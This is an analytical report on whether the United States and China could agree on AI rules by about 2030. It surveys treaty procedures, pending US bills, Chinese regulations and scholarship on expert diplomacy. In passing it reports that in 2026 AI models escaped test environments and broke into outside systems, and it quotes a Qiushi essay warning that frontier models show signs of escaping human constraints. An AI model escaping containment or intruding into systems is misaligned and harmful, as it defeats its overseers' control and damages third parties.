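# Can the United States and China Agree on AI Law in the Near Term?

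## What a settlement on AI law would be, and where Washington and Beijing stand

Most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China. No treaty on AI binds both countries. Their governments have discussed AI on and off since 2024, but whether such talks could soon produce shared rules is disputed.

The optimistic view dates from 2020, when researchers in Cambridge and Beijing argued that misunderstandings block cooperation on AI more than people tend to think, and that real disagreements block it less. Three years later, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Miranda Gabbott summed up their position as the claim that "a near-term settlement on international AI law is achievable". Gabbott admitted that none of the frameworks available at the time had come close to an enforceable settlement, and she did not expect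 relations between the United States and China to improve soon.

The claim is easier to test in December 2026 than it was then. This year AI models escaped from test environments and broke into outside computer systems, and officials in both countries now cite AI security incidents as reasons for common rules or tighter domestic ones. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, two months after their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both countries are also working on domestic AI laws, whose contents will affect what each could accept in a shared text.

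### A scale of outcomes

A settlement here means a set of AI rules that both the United States and China accept and act on. It need not be a treaty; governments also have several weaker instruments, which they use far more often.

| Outcome | What the two governments do | Legal force | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building measure | Take a modest step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that lowers the risk of misreading each other | Usually slight | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
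| Political commitment | Declare publicly what they will or will not do | None | The US–China pledge of 2015 against stealing trade secrets by hacking |
| Parallel rules | Adopt similar laws or standards separately, with no agreement between them | Binding at home only | The end of leaded gasoline for cars, in the US in 1996 and in China in 2000 |
| Binding treaty with verification | Ratify written obligations and let others check that they comply | Binding under international law | The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 |

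The arrangements are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to abandon, but that order is a poor guide to their usefulness. The hotline removed no missiles, yet it has outlasted the treaties that limited missile defenses and banned medium-range missiles. After the 2015 hacking pledge, security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies for a time, but by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, and they had no legal remedy. Neither country had any obligation to the other on leaded gasoline, and either could have changed its policy.

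Verification, or how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, sets the Chemical Weapons Convention apart. The United States and China both belong to it, and international inspectors visit chemical plants in both countries.

The cases that follow, from Cold War science diplomacy to the Shenzhen summit, each fall somewhere on this scale. Gabbott set no date for "near-term", which here means within a few years, so by about 2030. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. A verified AI treaty before 2030 would be very fast by comparison, but the weaker outcomes can come much sooner.

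### How each country enters a treaty

For the United States to join a treaty, the president's negotiators agree on a text, two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, and the president then ratifies it. In practice this takes votes from both parties. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997. In 1999 it rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests.

Presidents often avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, either on their own authority or under a power Congress has granted by ordinary law. Such an agreement can bind the country internationally as a treaty does, but a later president can easily leave it. For example, Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 without asking the Senate. Donald Trump withdrew from it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again.

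The State Council, China's cabinet, handles negotiations. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of fewer than 200 members that legislates between the full congress's annual sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and other important agreements. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval. Because the Communist Party's leadership settles its position beforehand, it is almost inconceivable that the Standing Committee would openly reject an agreement. Ratification can still be delayed, however. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and has still not ratified it.

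China's signature on an agreement means little until its leadership wants to ratify it, and the United States may not honor its own signature after the next election. Political commitments and most confidence-building measures need no vote in either country, which is a large part of their appeal.

### Who talks, and about which systems

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, and talks between experts who hold no official authority Track 2. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security since 2019. In political science, an epistemic community is a network of experts who share knowledge and policy aims and whose advice governments use.

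Most proposals for international rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since capability is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers often use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training starts.

### The United States: voluntary promises and pending bills

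US federal law places no binding safety requirements on frontier models. Some states, including California, have their own statutes, but a state cannot make treaties.

The second Trump administration began by removing what federal AI policy there was. Yaqi Li writes in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight at the same time, which Li sees as a reversal of the two countries' roles two years earlier.

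The rejection was only partial. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Wharton legal studies professor Werbach (2025) traced it to the administration's belief that AI is a race one country can win, which makes concerns such as bias and privacy secondary. But officials kept working on cybersecurity and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend, because failures there could damage national security. In Werbach's view, that left frontier safety as the one area of possible cooperation with China that carried over from Biden to Trump.

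US domestic policy on AI stayed light through the first half of 2026. The consultancy EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarizes a June executive order and lists the order's goals as promoting innovation and reducing burdensome regulation, with government and companies working together to protect their computer systems. Pressure for stricter rules grew after the summer's incidents. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups in asking that the government, not the companies, set mandatory standards for advanced AI. They argued that the companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding rules.

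The White House still chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here covers all AI, including systems far below human ability, since Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the phrase in place of "AI". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump described the pact as "morally binding", which concedes that it is not legally binding. Its wording leaves room for later laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

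Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Deadlines followed in December. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promised to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later. These promises are fairly concrete, but the companies made them to their own government, so they create no obligation toward China. Neither the press accounts nor the White House statement mentions a legal penalty for missing a deadline.

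Congress has produced many bills on the subject but no law. House members introduced two on July 23. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The other bill would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

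By early December three bills led the field. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, start a program of evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws standing. They part ways on how much the government does itself:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to check models.
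- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In the view of Hashim and colleagues, this would write into law what the Trump administration already does in effect.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before even internal use. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability.

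The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), one of its Democratic sponsors complained that at present "the companies write their own rules". Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, so even if it passed quickly in 2027, they wouldn't apply until late 2028 or after.

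Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the odds that some bill reaches a vote, but Trump can veto a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. The bills matter for a settlement with China because a government with no evaluators and no legal power over its own developers would struggle to carry out a treaty about them, even if it had signed in good faith.

### China: binding rules, and a general law still to come

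China has no single national AI law either, Caixin (财新网) noted in November in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). But it has binding rules for particular uses, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion have had to register them since 2022. Since 2023 companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Werbach judged China "more aggressive" than the United States in adopting AI laws, and these rules support that judgment.

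The rules have limited reach, however. The 2023 measures exempt research and development that provides no service to the public, so they do little to restrict a powerful model that a laboratory uses only internally. They deal with content and consumer services far more than with loss of control. Yan (闫, 2026) reports in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* that China also has nearly 200 "key standards" for AI, by the industry ministry's count. But many Chinese standards are recommendations.

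China's State Council put a draft of a general AI law on its work plan in 2023. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed the law up, according to the technology site IT Home (IT之家), in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The agency repeated the promise on November 3. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (Zhou 周, 2026) gives the fullest account. In it, the agency's Wang Ruomeng spoke of a "foundational and comprehensive" law, safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, and regular reviews so that officials can drop outdated rules. The agency would also press developers to disclose risks and to report incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang gave no date in that account, and the agency cannot pass laws, so its repeated promises are weak evidence that a law is close.

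Legal scholars play a visible part in this process. Werbach describes a scholar's draft law from early 2025 as a "stalking horse", a way to test reactions before the state commits.

Chinese officials sound much keener on international rules than American officials do. At the November briefing, Wang said that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone, and called for global rules within multilateral frameworks (Eastmoney [东方财富网], *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对*, 2026). Two weeks later, Qing Yuan (青原) warned in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 2026). According to the essay, AI in an intelligence explosion could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival.

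That is close to the language of Western AI safety researchers, and the party published it in its own journal, which shows that the concern is respectable in Beijing. But the essay is not a negotiating offer. It blames "individual countries" for repeated rounds of export controls and for small clubs that bypass the United Nations, and says the resulting loss of trust has stalled cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan also doubts that shared principles become rules on their own, because countries rank fairness, safety and development differently.

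*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on Qiushi's website (求是网), treats full consensus as out of reach in the short term and recommends starting with low-sensitivity topics, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It also insists that each state may choose its own way of regulating and that no one should impose a single template. On the scale of outcomes, this is a program for modest joint projects now and a general framework later.

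### Where domestic rules could meet

The two countries are most likely to adopt parallel rules on incident reporting. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would both require developers to report serious incidents, and China's planning agency wants Chinese developers to do the same. Qing Yuan gives a reason to match the details of these rules: during 2026, flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and differing national rules on what to report, and when, slowed the response.

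The two countries have fewer comparable rules on frontier development itself. China's binding rules apply mainly when a product reaches the public. The strongest American bill would apply earlier, during development in the laboratory, but it is still a draft, and the Chinese law that might correspond to it has no published timetable.

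## The 2020 Cambridge–Beijing paper and its case for optimism

In July 2019 researchers from Cambridge and Bath held a workshop with colleagues from Chinese and Japanese universities on how to build trust between people who work on AI in different countries. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) drew on that discussion to argue that there was reason for optimism. Its five authors worked at Cambridge, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

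The 2020 Cambridge–Beijing paper considers cooperation broadly, including joint research, common technical standards and agreements between governments. It covers cooperation between East Asia on one side and Europe and North America on the other. It treats mistrust between the United States and China as the most worrying, although its list of institutions at the workshop includes no American university.

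Their argument has four steps:

- Much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding, and less of it from real disagreement than people tend to suppose.
- Countries need common rules for some uses of AI only.
- They can agree on a practical rule while justifying it by different principles.
- Academics can help, because they can talk openly with foreign colleagues when officials and company staff often can't.

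ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expected deep disagreements between countries to persist, for example over how the individual relates to the state and how closely civilian and military industry should work together.

### How much of the mistrust is misunderstanding?

Their most detailed example is the translation of one phrase in the AI plan that China's State Council published in July 2017. The plan's goal is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "main", "major" or "primary", so a translator has to choose both the article and the adjective. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of China specialists, reads "the world's primary AI innovation center". ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues preferred "a primary AI innovation center of the world". They thought the stronger version had added to American alarm, and quoted Eric Schmidt, a former executive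 chairman of Google's parent company, who told an audience in 2017 that by 2030 the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI" and that their government had said so.

The paper's main authority was Fu, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*, Fu (2019) wrote that American fear came "partly from a misreading" of the plan, and that China wanted to be a global center, not the only one. The Chinese version of Fu's remarks uses the phrase "one of" the world's innovation centers (之一). This is clearer than the plan, which does not contain those characters.

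Fu's reading is grammatically possible, but grammar does not settle the matter. Chinese media were themselves divided in 2017, so Western translators did not invent the stronger reading. Yicai Global's *China issues guidelines on developing AI* used the phrase "a global innovation center", while Wang (2017), in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* on the website of China's state broadcaster, wrote that China expected to be "the world's premier" center.

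A different grammatical article would also leave the rest of the plan unchanged. In the DigiChina translation, the State Council wants to build a "first-mover advantage", to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition and to occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology" by 2030. It admits that China lags in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. In DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the translators described the plan as full of "vagaries and grandiose ambitions" but thought it also contained real signals. Schmidt's word "dominate" overstated the plan in either translation. Still, even with a perfect translation, an American official would have had good reason to see China as a competitor.

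The correction was more substantial on data privacy. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that Western writers seldom give evidence for the common claim that Chinese people care little about privacy and Chinese law does little to protect it. They pointed out that China's police ministry investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 of them for mishandling personal data. They also wrote that Chinese observers make a similar mistake when they treat American practice as typical of the whole West. Gabbott added that the United States has no general federal privacy law. China passed one in 2021. But these measures restrain companies far more than they restrain the police, and many Western critics are concerned about state surveillance.

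The authors made a similar case about China's social credit system, which Western media had described as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Scholars who studied the system found a loose collection of schemes, many of which dealt with fraud and local corruption. Financial institutions issued most of the scores. The authors acknowledged that people might have good reason to worry about the system, then or later. Their correction has held up, since no single national score has appeared.

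They also described a language barrier, since Chinese researchers usually read English but few Western researchers read Chinese. Even simple facts get lost. By one estimate cited in the paper, widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

These examples show that misunderstandings exist, some of them serious, but not how much of the mistrust would remain without them. The paper claims that misunderstanding matters more, relative to disagreement, than people think. Testing that claim would take some estimate of both, which the paper does not provide.

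Fu's later remarks count against the claim. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she was asked how the two countries could cooperate. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, she answered that few people saw much promise in it, and she blamed years of American efforts to block China's technological progress. Misunderstanding does not explain deliberate restrictions on a rival's technology, and better translation would not end them. Yet in August 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still spoke of "cultural clashes caused by misunderstanding". That language is convenient for Beijing because it lets it treat foreign objections as errors to correct, when some of them are conflicts of interest that call for bargaining.

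### Where countries need to agree

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought countries needed to agree on rules for some uses of AI but not all. In health care, they wrote, cultures may weigh the same trade-offs differently, so local standards may be necessary. They thought agreement mattered much more for military AI. Systems that respond faster than people can judge might turn an incident into a war, and although each country may gain an advantage by building them, all may be less safe if everyone does. Agreement also matters when a company develops AI in one region and sells it in another. They left it to joint research to work out more fully which uses need agreement and which can be governed locally.

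Leaving some uses of AI out of an agreement is reasonable, since no treaty covers everything and negotiators routinely omit what they cannot settle. But this supports optimism less than it seems to. Omitting health care, for example, shortens the agenda but does not make the remaining items easier to settle. The uses of AI that most need a common rule, such as weapons and the most capable models, are also those where each government would give up the most.

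Turbov (2026) made a related case from Cambridge in *Beyond the AI arms race*, arguing that international forums are already coming to agree on how to use AI against shared problems, without demanding uniform regulation. This is probably true, but governments find it much easier to agree on applying a technology than on limiting it.

### Shared rules without shared principles

The third step has a longer history in law and philosophy. In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a decision in a specific case but disagree about the principles behind it. For example, two judges may hold opposite theories of punishment and still agree that a particular sentence is too harsh. Sunstein thought that courts, and plural societies in general, could hardly function without such agreements.

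Suppose Washington and Beijing both required AI developers to guard against criminals stealing their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. American lawmakers might do so to protect private property, and Chinese regulators to preserve state control. Neither would have to accept the other's reason, or even discuss it.

John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", from 1993, requires more than agreement on rules. Rawls asked how citizens with different religions and philosophies could live under one constitution. His answer was that each group would support the same political rules for moral reasons found within its own beliefs. He contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only as long as the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Parties to an overlapping consensus would keep the rules even if they became strong enough to break them.

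ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues treated the two ideas as related and relied mostly on Rawls's. Their main example came from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who argued in 1996 that different traditions can support the same human rights. Buddhism gives the individual a much less special place in the cosmos than most Western philosophy does, yet both can justify the same protections. Gabbott found a similar overlap between Confucianism, which values social harmony, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which also says that everyone has "duties to the community".

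Human rights are a less encouraging precedent for the United States and China in particular. Two covenants turned the declaration into binding law, and each country has ratified only the one that suited it. The United States ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and China the one on economic, social and cultural rights. The paper's other example, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, is weaker still. It shows that countries with different philosophies can agree on a prohibition, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

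The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had already objected to this approach in 2009. Wong argued that if cultures agree on a norm but each justifies it in its own way, the norm may become too "thin" to tell anyone what to do. Another philosopher, Johnny Søraker, had conceded that such agreements may be fragile because nothing substantial supports them.

The authors replied that a norm is more secure when it has several independent justifications, because it can survive the failure of one. They agreed with Wong about two situations that they distinguished from a true overlapping consensus. In one, a culture uses practical arguments to force its values on others. In the other, several cultures agree for reasons that have little moral content.

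The reply works for specific norms but not for vague ones. People can justify "be fair" in any number of ways and still not know what it requires of them. But if a rule requires developers to report a stolen model within three days, everyone can tell when a developer breaks it.

The paper's evidence of common ground consists mostly of vaguer norms. Its five authors compared the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued in 2019, with Western counterparts and found substantial overlap. One author, Yi Zeng, worked at the academy. The Beijing principles call for AI that serves everyone, protects people's privacy, dignity and freedom, and is as fair, transparent and predictable as its developers can make it. The authors warned that countries may interpret and rank the same principles differently.

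Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, showed how much such interpretations can differ. All members of the G20, including the United States and China, have endorsed fairness in AI. They wrote that applying this principle to facial recognition meant banning it in the European Union, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognize people's ethnicity. The contrast still holds, although the EU law passed in 2024 is narrower than a full ban, because it prohibits sorting people by race from their biometric data.

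Sunstein's judges agree on how to decide a case without settling the theory behind it. Governments that sign AI principles do nearly the opposite, because they agree on abstract words but disagree about particular cases. The similarity between the Beijing and Western principles is therefore poor evidence that the two sides could agree on specific rules.

### What academics could contribute

The authors recommended joint research programs, better translations of important papers and policy documents, conferences that alternate between continents, and exchanges for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. None of these measures costs much or requires a government to sign an agreement.

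They then had to explain how such work could affect powerful states and companies. They appealed to research by Peter Haas and Emanuel Adler on expert networks that had shaped arms control and the protection of the ozone layer, and to the campaign against autonomous weapons. Their more recent evidence came from three cases:

- In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze footage. Outside scholars supported them, and Google did not renew the contract.
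- A group of 52 European experts strongly influenced the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, which laid out options for regulation.
- The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI after 15 months of consultation with American academics, companies and officials.

The European case has held up best, because the white paper led to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024. The Google employees' success was less lasting. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its published pledge not to build AI for weapons.

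In all three cases, experts or employees influenced a company or government they already had access to. None of the cases involved rival governments accepting a common rule. The authors acknowledged that the European and American consultations were regional, but inferred from the similarity of the resulting principles that ideas had crossed borders. That is plausible, but drafters in different places may instead have used the same words because they faced the same problems.

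### From the paper to a "near-term settlement"

Gabbott listed four arguments in the 2020 paper, the first being that a settlement on AI law is achievable in the near term. She was writing in the second half of 2023, after the UN Security Council had held its first meeting on AI that July. She had interviewed ÓhÉigeartaigh and quoted him on other points, but the wording of this argument is her own summary.

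This report's question differs from the paper's subject in scope and timing. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote mainly about ethics, standards and cooperation among researchers, with binding law as one possible result. They gave no date for any agreement, and warned that an effective response to much more powerful AI "may also require decades of work".

That last remark concerned future systems, and it followed the observation that most experts expected such systems to be decades away. If they were right, there was time to prepare. AI has since advanced much faster than most of those experts predicted, and diplomacy has no comparable way to speed up. This can be a reason for urgency, but it does not make an early agreement more likely.

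Gabbott was careful in other respects, writing that shallow accords are no foundation for lasting agreements. Mistrust between governments was already damaging the academic contacts that were meant to reduce it. She noted that American and Chinese researchers published more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, but that the number had fallen as political tension grew. In a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists that she cites, more than 42 percent of those of Chinese descent in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them.

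### The objection from interests and institutions

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues said a full discussion of power politics was beyond their paper's scope, but they accepted that it probably posed significant barriers and called for more research. Other scholars have since argued that it is the main obstacle.

Roberts and colleagues began with rivalry between states, which have to guess one another's intentions because no world government can enforce their promises. AI makes this problem worse because the same breakthrough can bring both economic and military advantage. International institutions could help by giving states a place to bargain and exchange information, but many of them work badly. They have more members and harder problems than their founders planned for, they are slow to reform, and their mandates overlap.

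Roberts and colleagues thought that talk of an AI "arms race" had itself damaged trust and made rivalry worse. They judged the barriers significant "though not insurmountable", partly because few governments would need to agree. Agreement among the United States, China and the EU might be enough to control the most important risks, whereas global health policy needs many more participants.

The critics opposed a powerful new agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and preferred better coordination among existing bodies. They also observed that the UN's climate science panel grew out of decades of international cooperation among experts, and that AI has no such foundation. Like the optimists of 2020, they valued expert networks but did not expect them to produce results quickly.

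Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues were less optimistic in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), a report for Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. They argued that competition for national advantage makes binding coordination close to impossible on many aspects of AI. In their view, the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept verification that would let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training processes. They concluded that enforceable agreements were politically untenable for both countries "at present".

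The two governments could understand each other's documents perfectly and still refuse an agreement for these reasons. The American reason is less convincing, since domestic law cannot constrain Chinese developers, and a government that worries about them has something to gain from an agreement. The Chinese objection applies only to intrusive verification, so it would not rule out a political commitment, a hotline or parallel rules.

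Wilkinson and colleagues accepted that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas. For broader coordination, they looked to a crisis, such as a financial collapse that AI causes or a loss of control over an AI system. Such an event could make inaction so damaging that governments would drop their resistance. They cited the new banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. The Chatham House report also cites the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked.

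Governments responded quickly to the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September they had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on assistance. Both the United States and China had joined them by the end of 1988. The International Atomic Energy Agency had prepared guidelines on both subjects before the disaster, which gave negotiators a starting point. Governments did not adopt a broader convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

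But countries can also agree on rules without a crisis. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, before either had done so. And crises do not reliably produce rules. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves described the global response to COVID-19 as disjointed and called it a cautionary tale.

Part of their diagnosis also went out of date quickly. In March they wrote that competition had brought discussions of global AI governance to a standstill, but by September the two governments had agreed to set up an incident channel. That agreement followed a summer of AI security incidents, roughly the sequence they had predicted, though on a small scale. It included no verification, so their stronger claim, about enforceable agreements, still stands.

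They recommended preparing for a disaster by drafting treaty texts in advance, agreeing on unacceptable risks, and giving public AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency. The Chatham House report also recommends channels between technical experts, which worked outside normal diplomacy during the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017. Academics would have much the same tasks as in the 2020 paper, but their work might have no visible effect for years and then become useful within weeks.

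### What American and Chinese documents have in common

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues illustrated the overlap between countries with a few sets of principles. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, tested it more systematically. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. These included laws, executive orders, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, and papers from AI companies. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people and companies. This was sensible, since governments often sign friendly declarations abroad that they do not apply at home.

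The researchers went through each document line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method they concerned. Two of them then independently judged how far the American and Chinese material agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all passages agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that the two sides mostly differed in understanding or emphasis.

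| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together government, companies and experts |
| Moderate | Failure under unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations of models; adversarial testing |
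| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

These results support the optimists on risks, except on privacy, where overlap was weak. The 2020 paper had used privacy as a leading example of a difference that people exaggerate. The finding weakens that example but does not refute it, because Siddiqui and colleagues looked only at documents about AI. They noted that they might have missed common ground in neighboring fields such as China's personal information law.

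The two countries had less in common on methods of governance. The topics with strong overlap are also the least demanding, since a government that consults experts or uses AI to find software flaws gives up no advantage to a rival. Overlap was weak on disclosure, liability and control over computing power, which are among the tools a legislator would need to write an enforceable law.

The two countries also differed widely in some areas rated moderate. The question in the American documents was whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than it already was. A Chinese state-linked research institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classified them under illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. Both countries had a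 form of registration, but it served different purposes. The American one applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, while the Chinese one covered services that could influence public opinion.

The sample has two weaknesses. Chinese companies supplied 13 of the documents and American companies only three. More seriously, much of the American evidence came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked by the time the study appeared. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that American policy had shown considerable continuity between earlier administrations. Some of what the order contained has since returned, for instance in the external audits that American companies accepted in 2026. Still, the study reflects spring 2024 and is not a reliable guide to the two governments' present positions.

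Even an updated version of the 2020 paper would not show that the two governments can reach an agreement. They can fear the same danger and want the same rule, yet each may still refuse to go first because it expects the other to cheat. Siddiqui and colleagues made a narrower claim, that common ground is a good place to begin talks. They suggested that governments discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals, while technical bodies deal separately with the safety of commercial products. Both proposals cover topics where a rule would do little to weaken either country against the other.

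### Which steps survive

The appeal to misunderstanding is the weakest part of the paper's case for optimism. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues identified real errors, and correcting them is worthwhile. But China's 2017 AI plan was competitive even when translated accurately, and the two governments' current disputes are mostly about conflicting interests.

The rest of the argument does not depend on it, because rivals who understand each other well can still accept, for different reasons, a rule that serves both. The case for selective agreement on practical rules therefore holds despite the structural objection, provided the rules are specific and neither side loses much by keeping them. This makes a political commitment, a confidence-building measure or some parallel rules realistic before 2030. It gives much less support to a binding treaty on frontier models.

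An agreement on these terms would be closer to Rawls's truce than to his overlapping consensus. It would last only as long as it suited both governments, and each would want a way to tell when it no longer suited the other. The 2020 paper has almost nothing on verification, which matters more when the parties trust each other less.

The paper's claim about academics remains open. The cases from Google, Brussels and the Pentagon do not show that experts can bring rival governments to a common rule. The paper devotes one sentence to the two precedents that might show this, Cold War arms control and the protection of the ozone layer.

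## Arms control scientists and ozone chemists as precedents

The American political scientist Peter Haas helped make the nuclear and ozone agreements standard examples of expert influence. In the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) tried to explain how governments coordinate policy on problems their leaders do not understand.

### Haas's theory of expert influence

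The members of an epistemic community may come from different disciplines, but in Haas's definition they share four things:

- Values that give them a reason to act, such as a duty to protect future generations.
- Beliefs about causes, for instance that a certain gas destroys ozone.
- Standards for judging evidence, which let them settle disputes among themselves.
- A policy project, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their expertise for the public good.

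Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes. A trade association has a policy aim but does not qualify, because it will usually keep lobbying whatever the evidence. Economists as a profession do not qualify either, because they share methods but have no common policy aim.

Leaders facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know which policy would serve their country, so they ask specialists. The specialists explain what causes the problem and which remedies could work, and this narrows the choices politicians consider. Some specialists take jobs in ministries or international organizations, where their views become routine. If this happens in several countries, or if one government persuades others, national positions converge.

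Haas thought that the preferences of strong states still limit how far any government follows expert advice, and that politics tends to decide the matter when experts split into factions. He also acknowledged that earlier studies had found scientists' influence on American policy to be slight and short-lived, and that governments guarded their independence on technical questions as closely as on security.

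### Pugwash and the test ban

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Participants are supposed to come as individuals, but governments did not always respect this. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of new histories of the movement, notes that the Chinese government controlled its delegation and that American members at times kept in close contact with the White House. China sent scientists until 1960, then stayed away until 1985.

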